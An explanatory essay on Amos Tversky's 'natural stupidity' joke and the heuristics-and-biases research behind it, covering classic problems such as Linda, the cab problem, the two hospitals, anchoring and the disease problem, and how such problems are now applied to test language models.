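# Amos Tversky's "natural stupidity" and the use of heuristics-and-biases research to test AI systems

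## Tversky's remark and the research it described

"Heuristics and biases" is a research programme in psychology that Amos Tversky (1937–1996) and Daniel Kahneman (1934–2024) began in Jerusalem in 1969. They studied judgement under uncertainty, which is how people estimate a chance or a quantity when they can't know the answer for certain, as when a juror judges a defendant's guilt or an investor predicts next year's value of the dollar. They wrote short questions that logic or statistics could answer, gave them to students and trained scientists, and found that people's errors tended to go in the same direction. Since 2022, researchers have given those questions, and new ones designed in the same way, to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some models have given the same wrong answers as people, but the implications are disputed.

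Amos Tversky joked that he studied natural stupidity rather than artificial intelligence. The best-known wording is in Michael Lewis's *The Undoing Project* (2016), a book about Tversky's friendship with Daniel Kahneman: "My colleagues, they study artificial intelligence; me, I study natural stupidity." The economist Richard Thaler, who counted Tversky as a friend and mentor, had published a different version in 2015, when the website Edge asked scientists and writers, "What do you think about machines that think?" In Thaler's version, someone asked Tversky what he thought about AI, and Tversky answered that he did not know much about it because his specialty was natural stupidity. Thaler added that this was a joke and that Tversky did not think people were stupid. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein told the same story, with the same caveat, in a 2016 *New Yorker* essay.

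None of these versions appeared until nearly twenty years after Tversky's death, and no printed source from his lifetime has turned up. The versions may also not be independent. In *How Two Trailblazing Psychologists Turned the World of Decision Science Upside Down*, Lewis (2016) recalls that he first heard of Tversky and Kahneman from Thaler and Sunstein's review of his baseball book *Moneyball*. Thaler knew Tversky well, so there is little reason to doubt that Tversky made some such joke, but his exact words are uncertain.

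Thaler's added remark fits what Tversky and Kahneman said elsewhere. A Macmillan textbook page quotes Tversky in 1985 on the problems the two had devised, "All our problems fooled us, too." In a *Guardian* interview excerpted in Farnam Street's *Daniel Kahneman*, Kahneman said he had never felt that he was studying mankind's stupidity "in the third person". Stanford University News Service's 1996 obituary, *Amos Tversky, leading decision researcher, dies at 59*, reports Tversky's admission that after years of studying these errors he still sometimes caught himself making them. He also liked to say that "advertisers and used car salesmen" already knew much of what he had found.

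### What the programme studied

The work began with Kahneman's idea that people don't do statistics in their heads when they face a problem with a statistically correct answer. He and Tversky wrote an unusual statistics exam to test this on the people least likely to accept it. According to Lewis, Tversky gave the questions to roomfuls of people who used statistics for a living, first at the annual meeting of the American Psychological Association in the summer of 1969 and then at a conference of mathematical psychologists. Two of them had written statistics textbooks.

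One question went roughly like this. The average IQ of the eighth-graders in a city is 100. You pick 50 of them at random for a study, and the first child you test has an IQ of 150. What average should you now expect for all 50? Nothing about the first child changes what to expect of the other 49, whose expected average is still 100. So the answer is

(150 + 49 × 100) / 50 = 101.

The intuitive answer, 100, is wrong because random sampling does not make the remaining children likely to score slightly below average and offset the first child's high score. Tversky and Kahneman later wrote in *Judgment under Uncertainty* that deviations are diluted rather than corrected as a chance process continues.

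This example illustrates three terms that recur throughout this research. A *norm* is the standard for judging an answer right or wrong, here the rule for working out an expected average. A *bias*, which in this sense has nothing to do with social prejudice, is a systematic departure from the norm. Answers that pile up at 100 show a bias, whereas answers scattered evenly around 101 would contain error but no bias. A *heuristic* is a simple rule of judgement that usually works well but sometimes produces predictable errors. The heuristic here might be "expect a sample to look like the population it came from", which works well for large samples but poorly for small ones.

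*Judgment under Uncertainty*, published in *Science* in 1974, argued that people reduce the hard task of assessing probabilities to a few easier operations, such as judging how closely a person resembles a stereotype or how readily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called these heuristics "quite useful" and compared them with the way people judge distance. The more sharply we see an object, the nearer it seems. This rule has some validity because distant things do look hazier than near ones, but it makes people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them on very clear days. The direction of the error can therefore be predicted from the viewing conditions.

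Researchers study mistakes because a wrong answer that many people share, and that shifts predictably when the question changes, narrows down how they could have reached it. A correct answer is compatible with almost any method, including the official one. Students of vision had long worked in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards at its ends and the other has them pointing inwards. Psychologists draw such figures to learn how vision works, not to show that eyesight is bad. Chase, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Visions of rationality*, likewise describe the heuristics-and-biases problems as situations that researchers select because ordinary reasoning in them leads to violations of probability theory. Because the questions are chosen for their power to mislead, the results do not show how often people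 go wrong in daily life.

In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) gave three related reasons for focusing on error: errors expose limitations that people might then work on, they often reveal the psychological processes behind a judgement, and they help to show which principles of logic and statistics are foreign to human intuition. They also explained that this kind of error bothers people more than an illusion does because mistakes in reasoning are embarrassing and look avoidable, whereas nobody feels ashamed of misjudging the length of a line. The psychologist Eldar Shafir made the same observation to Lewis, and Marcus and Davis repeat it in *Review of The Undoing Project*: people shown a visual illusion blame their eyes, but people shown one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples feel insulted.

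The reaction was also partly a matter of timing. In the two decades after the Second World War, psychologists had used the norms themselves to describe actual behaviour. They modelled risky choices with expected utility theory and changes of belief with Bayes' rule, the law of probability for updating a belief on new evidence. These models portrayed people as nearly optimal decision-makers, so elementary errors by intelligent people were surprising. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that, although errors were only a method for studying thought, "the method has become a significant part of the message", and that this may have encouraged a view of the human intellect which some critics found unfairly negative.

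Kahneman and Tversky also cautioned that a mismatch between a response and an established fact or accepted rule is not enough to show an error, since the subject may have misunderstood the question or the experimenter may have misread the answer. They distinguished two kinds of genuine error with an example from squash, in which a game can run to 9 points or to 15. They asked players who knew some statistics which length the better player should prefer, and most thought it made no difference. When the players heard that upsets are less likely in a longer game, just as odd results are less likely in a larger sample, nearly all of them immediately accepted the argument and admitted their mistake. They had known the rule but failed to see that it applied, which Kahneman and Tversky called an error of application. If they had rejected the argument, it would have been an error of comprehension.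 An experimenter cannot tell from a single wrong answer which kind of error occurred, whether the answer came from a person or an AI system.

### Natural stupidity among AI researchers

The pun had appeared in print in computer science by 1976, with a different target. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, wrote as an insider who was fond of AI's weird ideas but worried that the field was on the border of crackpottery. Nothing connects the paper with Tversky's joke, and two people could easily have thought of the pun independently. The stupidity McDermott meant was his colleagues' habit of giving parts of their programs psychological names that they had not justified. A researcher who sets out to write a program that understands English, and calls its main loop "understanding", has assumed what he was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott warned that such a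 researcher may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in Ringle, *Psychological Studies and Artificial Intelligence*).

The warning applies almost unchanged to testing AI systems with heuristics-and-biases research. "Anchoring" is the pull of a previously seen number on a later estimate, and "base-rate neglect" is giving too little weight to how common something is. Psychologists gave these names to patterns they found in human answers over many experiments. Using the same names for a computer program's wrong answers may assume that the program reached them in the same way people do. "Human-like error" is a safer term because it means only a wrong answer of the kind people typically give, whatever its cause.

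Martin Ringle, a computer scientist at Vassar College, thought AI researchers should make more use of psychology. In 1983, he complained that they took their ideas about the mind from introspection even when they professed an interest in human data. One of them had made "observe or define some learning competence" the first step in building a program that learns, and had then defined the competence from his own intuition, without reference to educational psychologists' findings. Ringle wanted researchers to borrow the experimenters' vocabulary because it commits them to fewer claims about the mind. For example, "anaphora resolution" accurately describes what a program does when it matches pronouns to the nouns they stand for, whether or not it understands the words.

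Ringle took up four objections from colleagues who saw AI as engineering. One was that inventing a trick for the problem at hand is often quicker than running experiments on people. Ringle agreed, but pointed out that each new problem then needs a new trick, while human shortcuts such as analogy and rough approximation work on many tasks. His example was the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who drew its methods from studying how people solve problems. Those methods became the basis for much of the work on planning and robotics over the next two decades. Another objection was that experimenters can rarely isolate one mental process from the others. Ringle thought this could help. People use sound, grammar and meaning together when they listen to speech, and this led designers in the 1970s to build systems that did the same, with fairly high accuracy on vocabularies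 of a thousand words or more.

Another objection was that brains and digital computers are too different for one to be a guide to the other. Ringle answered that nobody had shown which differences matter for intelligence, and that if somebody did, it would be a reason to study people harder and perhaps to redesign the computers. The last objection was that machines already outdid people at some tasks, such as proving theorems, and had nothing to learn from them there. Ringle called all four objections strong, but he didn't reply directly to this one. Near the end of the paper he more or less conceded it, saying that psychological studies have no immediate relevance to some areas of automatic deduction.

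His best evidence was a human error that changed an AI theory. Roger Schank's programs understood stories using "scripts", stored outlines of what normally happens on a particular kind of occasion, such as a visit to the dentist. Each kind of occasion had its own script. In 1979 Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner gave people several stories that shared an underlying pattern, such as visits to a doctor, a dentist and a chiropractor, and later tested their memory. The readers regularly placed events from one story in another. Separate, fixed scripts could not explain this confusion, so Schank replaced them with smaller units of memory that several kinds of occasion share and that the mind assembles when it needs them. As with a visual illusion, the mistake revealed how the system stores what it knows.

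Ringle also described a problem that he could not solve and that still exists. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had called it the grain problem, and it concerns the level of detail at which we should compare a person with a computer. If both do a sum, we could compare the intermediate figures that each would write down, or the finer steps of looking up each pair of digits in a stored addition table, though it is hard to say what would count as evidence of those finer steps in a person. Two systems can match at one level and have nothing in common at the next. Ringle wrote that people had made extravagant claims in the past based on programs whose behaviour only superficially resembled human behaviour. He saw no general remedy, only special care in each case, preferably from teams that included psychologists.

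### From joke to proposal

By the 2010s companies and public bodies were using programs that learn from data to help decide whom to hire, treat or lend to. Thaler's essay for Edge was optimistic about this, citing a long line of research in which simple statistical models beat experts at routine decisions. He was troubled by people's reluctance to hand such decisions over. Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, had the opposite worry, that learning systems had in some cases reproduced or even amplified human errors. They proposed that machine-learning researchers look for the reasons in decades of psychological research on human error. This went further than Tversky's joke, because it used the study of natural stupidity to understand the failures of artificial systems. Their position is compatible with Thaler's, since a model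 can beat an expert on average and still share some of the expert's faults.

Rich and Gureckis group the causes of bias under three heads, and each is easy to illustrate.

- *Small and incomplete datasets.* Tversky and Kahneman reported that even experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and greatly overestimated the chance that a result would hold up on repetition. A diagnostic program that has seen only a handful of patients with a rare condition is badly placed in the same way: accidents of those few cases can look like rules.
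- *Learning from the results of one's own decisions.* A recruiter finds out how the people she hired turned out and never finds out about the ones she rejected. If she wrongly distrusts some type of candidate, she will collect no evidence against her view. A lending program that retrains on the repayment records of its own borrowers has the same gap in its data.
- *Biased inference and evaluation.* Here the evidence may be adequate and the fault lies in how someone weighs it. Psychologists who conduct selection interviews, Tversky and Kahneman observed, often feel confident in their predictions even when they know the research showing how fallible interviews are. On the machine side, developers who score a hiring program by its agreement with past human decisions will count a copied mistake as a success.

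The argument is strong because it concerns shared causes. A person and a program that learn from too few cases will both go wrong, and the reason does not depend on their thinking alike. The argument is a weaker guide to any particular system, because finding a similar error does not show what caused it.

With language models, another possible cause is the way developers make them. A *language model* is a mathematical function with billions or more adjustable numbers. It takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. In the first stage of training, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and after each batch of predictions adjusts the numbers slightly to make the text that actually came next more probable. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings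 of its own answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. The text that a user gives the model is the *prompt*. The model answers by producing one piece of text, adding it to the prompt, and repeating. Because it normally picks each piece partly at random, the same prompt can produce different answers, so careful experimenters ask a question many times. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have trained, often on problems whose answers a computer can check, to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

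The programs of Ringle's day needed a good deal of preparation before anyone could compare them with a human subject, but a language model needs almost none. Most of the classic problems are *vignettes*, short written scenarios with a question at the end, and an experimenter can paste one into a prompt word for word. However, Tversky and Kahneman's problems have been in journals, textbooks and popular books for half a century, generally with both the typical wrong answer and the correct one, and a model may well have been trained on this material. Researchers call the presence of a test in the training text *contamination*. It can push a model's answer towards the textbook solution or towards the famous mistake.

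## Experiments on people: how a bias is shown

Most heuristics-and-biases experiments follow one of two designs, and AI researchers later copied both. In one, the experimenter asks a question that can be answered using a law of probability and compares people's answers with the correct one. In the other, the experimenter writes two versions of a question that deserve the same answer and assigns people to the versions at random, so the two groups should be alike apart from what they read. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change of version caused the difference, even if nobody knows the right answer. This second design tests *coherence*, which means whether a set of judgements are consistent with one another under logic or probability.

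Researchers show each version to a separate group because people who see both can notice what has changed. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people treat anything that varies between questions as relevant. In one experiment they cite, people started using a piece of irrelevant information because it was the only thing that differed between the problems. Showing everyone both versions can therefore create the intuition that the experimenter set out to measure.

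### Linda and the conjunction rule

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second option.

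That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Write A for "Linda is a bank teller" and B for "Linda is active in the feminist movement". Then

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) ≥ P(A and B),

since no probability is less than zero. This is the conjunction rule, and the *conjunction fallacy* is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. The proof uses no facts about Linda. One student might think there is a 2% chance that she works in a bank and another might say 30%, and neither has broken any law. The error is in the relation between two judgements.

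In an earlier version of the test, Tversky and Kahneman hid the two statements in a list of eight, which people ranked from most to least probable. They expected even beginners to notice the repetition and rank the combined statement lower. But across the Linda problem and a similar one, 88% of the rankings broke the rule. Doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics, did about as badly as undergraduates who had taken none.

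Their explanation was the *representativeness* heuristic, in which people judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Kahneman and Tversky introduced the idea in their 1972 article *Subjective Probability*, where they proposed that a sample seems probable if it resembles the population it came from and reflects the main features of the process that produced it. To test this on Linda, they asked another 88 students how much she resembled the typical member of each group. Most (85%) put active feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and bank tellers last. That order is sensible for resemblance, but other people had ranked the probabilities in the same order, and the average rankings on the two questions had a correlation of .98 (1 is perfect agreement). Judging probability by resemblance leads to an error here because adding a detail can make a description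 fit a person better but can never make it more probable.

People can tell resemblance and frequency apart when the question makes them think about frequency. For example, 68% of one group of Stanford students said that weighing between 124 and 125 pounds was more representative of a female Stanford student than weighing more than 135. In a different group, 78% said that more female students weighed over 135 pounds than between 124 and 125.

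Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the conjunction rule. They also wrote a problem about a health survey of men in British Columbia, which asked people to estimate how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one. The table gives the share of people who broke the rule in several versions of the two problems.

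| Version | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Linda: the same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Linda: choose a statement to bet on for $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement; graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
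| Heart attacks: estimate percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Heart attacks: the same, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Heart attacks: estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Heart attacks: the same, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

The same law of probability applies in every row, yet the error rate ranges from 85% down to 11%. Each rate describes how particular people answered a particular question, so it makes little sense to ask how often people in general commit the conjunction fallacy.

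The pattern of errors is more informative than any single percentage because it tests an explanation. If resemblance causes the mistake, people should stop making it when the resemblance is removed. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule. In another version of the health survey, 58% judged it more probable that a certain Mr. F. was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman then changed the question so that Mr. F. had had the heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55. The separate probabilities were the same as before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

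They also had to rule out misunderstandings. Someone might read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist", and could then rank "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more probable without violating the laws of probability. To check for this kind of reading, they asked internists to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have them. On average, 91% of the rankings put a rare symptom combined with a common one above the rare symptom alone. Asked afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians said they had assumed the patient might have other symptoms besides the ones listed in each option.

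One experiment used a dice game that avoided the words "and" and "probability". Players picked a sequence of colors and won $25 if it turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose between red-green-red-red-red and green-red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so it can never turn up without the shorter one. But it also has a higher proportion of green, which makes it look more like the die. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence. Critics still dispute whether the answers to the Linda problem are errors, but their alternative readings are hard to apply to this game.

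### The cab problem

In the Linda problem, the conjunction rule only determines which of two probabilities can't be the larger, but the cab problem has a numerical answer. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness identified the cab as Blue. When the court tested the witness under the same conditions, the witness identified each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

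Imagine 100 such accidents, with the cabs involved in the same proportions as in the city. Fifteen involve Blue cabs, and the witness correctly calls 12 of them Blue. The other 85 involve Green cabs, and the witness wrongly calls 17 of those Blue. So the witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (0.80 × 0.15) / (0.80 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.85) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41.

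The cab is more likely to be Green, despite the witness. But Tversky and Kahneman (1981) report in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* that a large number of people answered slightly different versions of the problem, and their most common answer was 80%. This was also the median (the middle answer when all are put in order). It matches the witness's reliability and doesn't take the 15% into account.

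Variations on the problem suggest that people understand and use base rates, but that more specific evidence can lead them to neglect them. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the witness, almost everyone answered 15%. When they made the two companies the same size but said that Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents, the median answer fell to 60%, although Bayes' rule gives the same answer for this version as for the original. They argued that the accident figures suggest a cause, such as reckless drivers at the Green company, whereas the number of cabs on the road doesn't suggest anything about a particular cab. Maya Bar-Hillel kept the original proportions but replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, which 80% of the rarer cabs and 20% of the more common ones carried. The correct answer was still 41%, and the median answer was 48%.

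Expertise in the subject doesn't prevent this. In a 1978 study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely it was that someone who tested positive had the disease. If the test never misses a case, then among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and almost half said 95%.

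Bayes' rule can also set a standard when nobody can work out the correct answer to either question. In an experiment from Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, people read short personality descriptions and judged the chance that each belonged to an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group read that the descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that they came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Who can say how strongly a liking for mathematical puzzles points to an engineer? Call the strength of a description's evidence L. The odds that it belongs to an engineer should be (70/30) × L in the first group and (30/70) × L in the second. Dividing one by the other makes L disappear:

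(70/30) / (30/70) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.44.

Whatever people think of the description, the odds in the first group should be more than five times those in the second, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. Kahneman and Tversky wrote one description, of a man called Dick, to give no clue to his profession. People in both groups put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 50%, though without any description they had correctly said 70% or 30%, depending on the group.

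### The two hospitals

A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. Over a year, which hospital records more days when over 60% of the babies are boys? The options are the larger hospital, the smaller one, and "about the same".

The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from the average. If each birth is like a fair coin toss, the chance of at least 10 boys among 15 babies is about 15%, and the chance of at least 28 among 45 is about 7%. Over a year, that is roughly 55 days at the smaller hospital and 25 at the larger.

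In the 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 21 students chose the larger hospital, 21 the smaller and 53 "about the same". But the 95 students had not all answered the same question. Watson reports in *Preservice Mathematics Teachers' Understanding of Sampling* that 50 were asked about "more" such days and 45 about "less", which reverses the correct answer. In each group 20% were right and 56% said "about the same". That makes 19 correct answers, and adding the two groups together by hospital, rather than by whether the answer was right, gives exactly the 1974 figures. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion. People guessing among three options would be right a third of the time, so 20% suggests that something drew them to one wrong answer. In a 1973 draft of the article, Tversky and Kahneman added that a $1 bonus for the correct answer had not helped.

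They attributed the result to representativeness. "More than 60% boys" resembles the population of half boys equally well whatever the number of births. They also said that the effect of sample size is "evidently not part of people's repertoire of intuitions", which was too strong. Noll and Sharma (2014), in *Qualitative meta-analysis on the Hospital Task*, collected later studies where small changes to the question made a large difference. When Bar-Hillel raised the figure from 60% to 70% boys, the smaller hospital became the most common answer. Jonathan Evans and A. E. Dusoir asked about days when all the babies were boys, or about a single day instead of a year, or both, and 48 of 60 students chose correctly. They had also removed the option "about the same", which probably helped, since 11 of 20 answered the original wording correctly without that option.

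Bar-Hillel argued that 60% doesn't seem unusual enough to make people think about sample size. Kahneman and Tversky later accepted that people who lack a generally valid intuition about sample size may still find the principle compelling in particular cases. The squash players, for example, found it compelling. The hospital problem shows that many people fail to apply the principle in that case, but it doesn't show that they have no grasp of it.

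### Anchors

In their anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then told people to estimate the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% for the group given 10 and 45% for the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

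Neither 25 nor 45 is a bias on its own. The norm is that the two groups should have given roughly the same estimates, because a random number carries no information about the United Nations. In a question without the wheel, Kahneman and Tversky asked some people for the probability that Turkey had more than 5 million inhabitants, and others for the probability that it had fewer than 65 million. The two groups' median guesses at the population were then 17 million and 35 million. But Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that these people could reasonably have supposed that an experimenter would choose figures near the truth. People who had just watched a wheel produce the number had no such reason to think it was close.

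Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a measure of the size of the effect in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). Their *anchoring index* is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

For the United Nations question, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. The Turkey figures give 18/60, or 0.30. Jacowitz and Kahneman chose their anchors more systematically, using the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from people who had seen no anchor. Their average index over 15 quantities was about 0.49.

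The index depends on the choice of anchors, so comparing it across experiments takes care. If the anchors are absurdly far apart, the denominator grows but people's estimates may not move any further, so the index shrinks. The index also doesn't show which group's estimates moved. For that, an experimenter needs a third group with no anchor, like the one Jacowitz and Kahneman used.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median estimate was 512. The other group saw the same numbers in descending order, and their median estimate was 2,250. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards, so the descending order gave them a larger starting point. Both medians were far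 below the correct answer, 40,320.

### The disease problem and loss aversion

The disease problem concerns choices rather than estimates. Participants read that an unusual disease will probably kill 600 people, then choose between two programmes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told one group of 152 students that Programme A would save 200 people, while Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. They told a second group of 155 that 400 people would die under Programme C, while under Programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

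If 200 of the 600 live, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. But 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second. A *framing effect* is a change in people's choices when the same options are described differently. Again, no individual answer is wrong, because a cautious person can prefer the sure option and a bolder person the gamble. But on Tversky and Kahneman's account, a rational person's preference doesn't depend on the description.

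They explained the shift with *prospect theory*, which they had published in 1979. In the older expected utility theory, a rational person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In prospect theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as their current situation, and replace the stated probabilities with "decision weights" that exaggerate small probabilities and understate moderate and large ones. Each extra dollar gained or lost also matters less than the one before, so the difference between gaining $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and $120.

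In a later version of the theory, from 1992, Tversky and Kahneman gave the value function a definite form:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses.

Their estimate of α, 0.88, came from choices about money, but it is good enough to illustrate the disease problem if we leave the probabilities as stated. Saving 200 people for sure has a value of 200^0.88, or about 106. A one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of 600^0.88 / 3, or about 93, so the sure option is better. When the outcomes are described as deaths, the sure loss of 400 has a value of about −195λ and the gamble about −186λ, so the gamble is better.

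*Loss aversion* means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and the *loss-aversion coefficient*, λ, is the ratio between the two. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate in 1992 was 2.25. If we ignore the curvature, a person with this coefficient would turn down a coin toss that could lose them $100 unless they stood to win at least $225. The calculation shows that loss aversion isn't needed to explain the disease problem, though it is a popular explanation. Both options in the deaths version are losses, so λ multiplies both and can't change which is better, and the reversal comes from the curve. Measuring loss aversion requires choices that mix gains with losses, so a study that finds a framing effect on this problem has not measured it.

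### Answering an easier question

Representativeness explains people's answers about Linda and perhaps those about the hospitals. The second heuristic in the 1974 article is *availability*, which Tversky and Kahneman (1973) had already described. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things are easier to remember, but famous and vivid things are also easier to remember. When people heard a list of men's and women's names, they thought it contained more women if the women were more famous, and more men if the men were.

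Availability can produce a conjunction error too. One group of students estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would find in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position they would find. Every seven-letter "ing" word has "n" in the sixth position, but the median estimate was 13.4 for "ing" words and 4.7 for words with "n" in the sixth position. When other students had a minute to list words of one kind or the other, they produced an average of 6.4 "ing" words but only 2.9 words with "n" in the sixth position.

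In 2002, Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick proposed a common description for these cases. In *attribute substitution*, a person who has to judge one thing instead judges another that comes to mind more readily, and usually doesn't notice the switch. When asked how probable it is that Linda is a bank teller, people report how much she resembles one. When asked how many women were on the list, they report how easily they recall the women's names. The idea also explains why people ignore the number of engineers in a group when they judge whether Dick is an engineer, since that number has no effect on how much he resembles one. Kahneman and Frederick did not count anchoring as substitution, because a person who has seen the number 65 still estimates the percentage of African countries in the UN, though some values have become more prominent.

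Researchers can test for substitution by asking a separate group the easier question. Tversky and Kahneman did this in the Linda study, where they asked 88 students about resemblance. They repeated the procedure with physicians, and in all five medical problems the correlation between average judgements of probability and of representativeness was above .95. This is strong evidence that the two judgements have something in common, but averages over many people can't show that each person answered the easier question instead of the harder one.

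Frederick went on to ask why some people resist the easy answer. His *Cognitive Reflection Test* (2005) has three questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but most people think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. The other two questions also have an easy wrong answer. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, 100 machines take 5 minutes to make 100 widgets, though "100 minutes" comes to mind first. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, it covers half the lake in 47 days, not 24.

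Among 3,428 people, mostly students, Frederick found an average score of 1.24 out of 3. A third got nothing right and 17% got everything right. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half of the students had a perfect score. The test is useful because each question has one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer, so an experimenter can separate the tempting mistake from ordinary arithmetic errors. Frederick took it to measure people's tendency to check their first thought. But it also requires some skill with numbers, so a low score doesn't show which of the two a person lacks.

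### Replications

Many famous findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the experiments, but anchoring and the disease problem held up in one large project. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the first report of the Many Labs project, repeated 13 studies with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. They included four anchoring questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman, such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. All four effects appeared again and were larger than in the original. The disease problem also replicated, though the effect was only about half its original size. Two studies of subtle cues, in which people saw an American flag or a picture of money before answering questions about their opinions, showed almost no effect.

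In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Kai Ruggeri and colleagues gave 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages the choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article. They changed only the currencies and amounts, and had everyone answer every question. The original result held for 94% of the items, and 12 of the 13 contrasts that prospect theory predicts appeared, though the effects were often weaker and differed between countries.

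The loss-aversion coefficient has held up fairly well as an average. Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.96, a little below the 1992 estimate of 2.25. The individual estimates vary a great deal with the method and the people tested, so neither figure is a constant of human nature. The percentages in the original problems vary in the same way. Because the directions of these effects are well established but their sizes are not fixed, a researcher comparing a new group with people needs answers from people who were given the same wording under the same conditions.

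### Groups, individuals and mechanisms

A difference between two groups doesn't show how any one person would have answered both versions. In the disease problem, 72% chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 78% chose the gamble when they were described as deaths. Suppose that everyone has a settled answer to each version and that the two groups are typical of the same population. The percentages add up to 150, so at least 50% of people would switch from the sure option to the gamble, as predicted. The true figure could be as high as 72%, and in that case another 22% would switch the opposite way. The group percentages could also be the same if people had no settled answers and each person chose as though by a weighted lottery, with the weights depending on the wording.

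In another pair of choices from the 1981 article, 78% of people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When both chances were a quarter as large, only 42% preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that prospect theory predicts the direction in which a group will shift, but does not predict that every individual will reverse their choice.

To show that a person is inconsistent, an experimenter needs more than one answer from them. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices on one page. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. 73% of people took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together offer a 25% chance of winning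 $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the combined options side by side, all of them chose the better pair.

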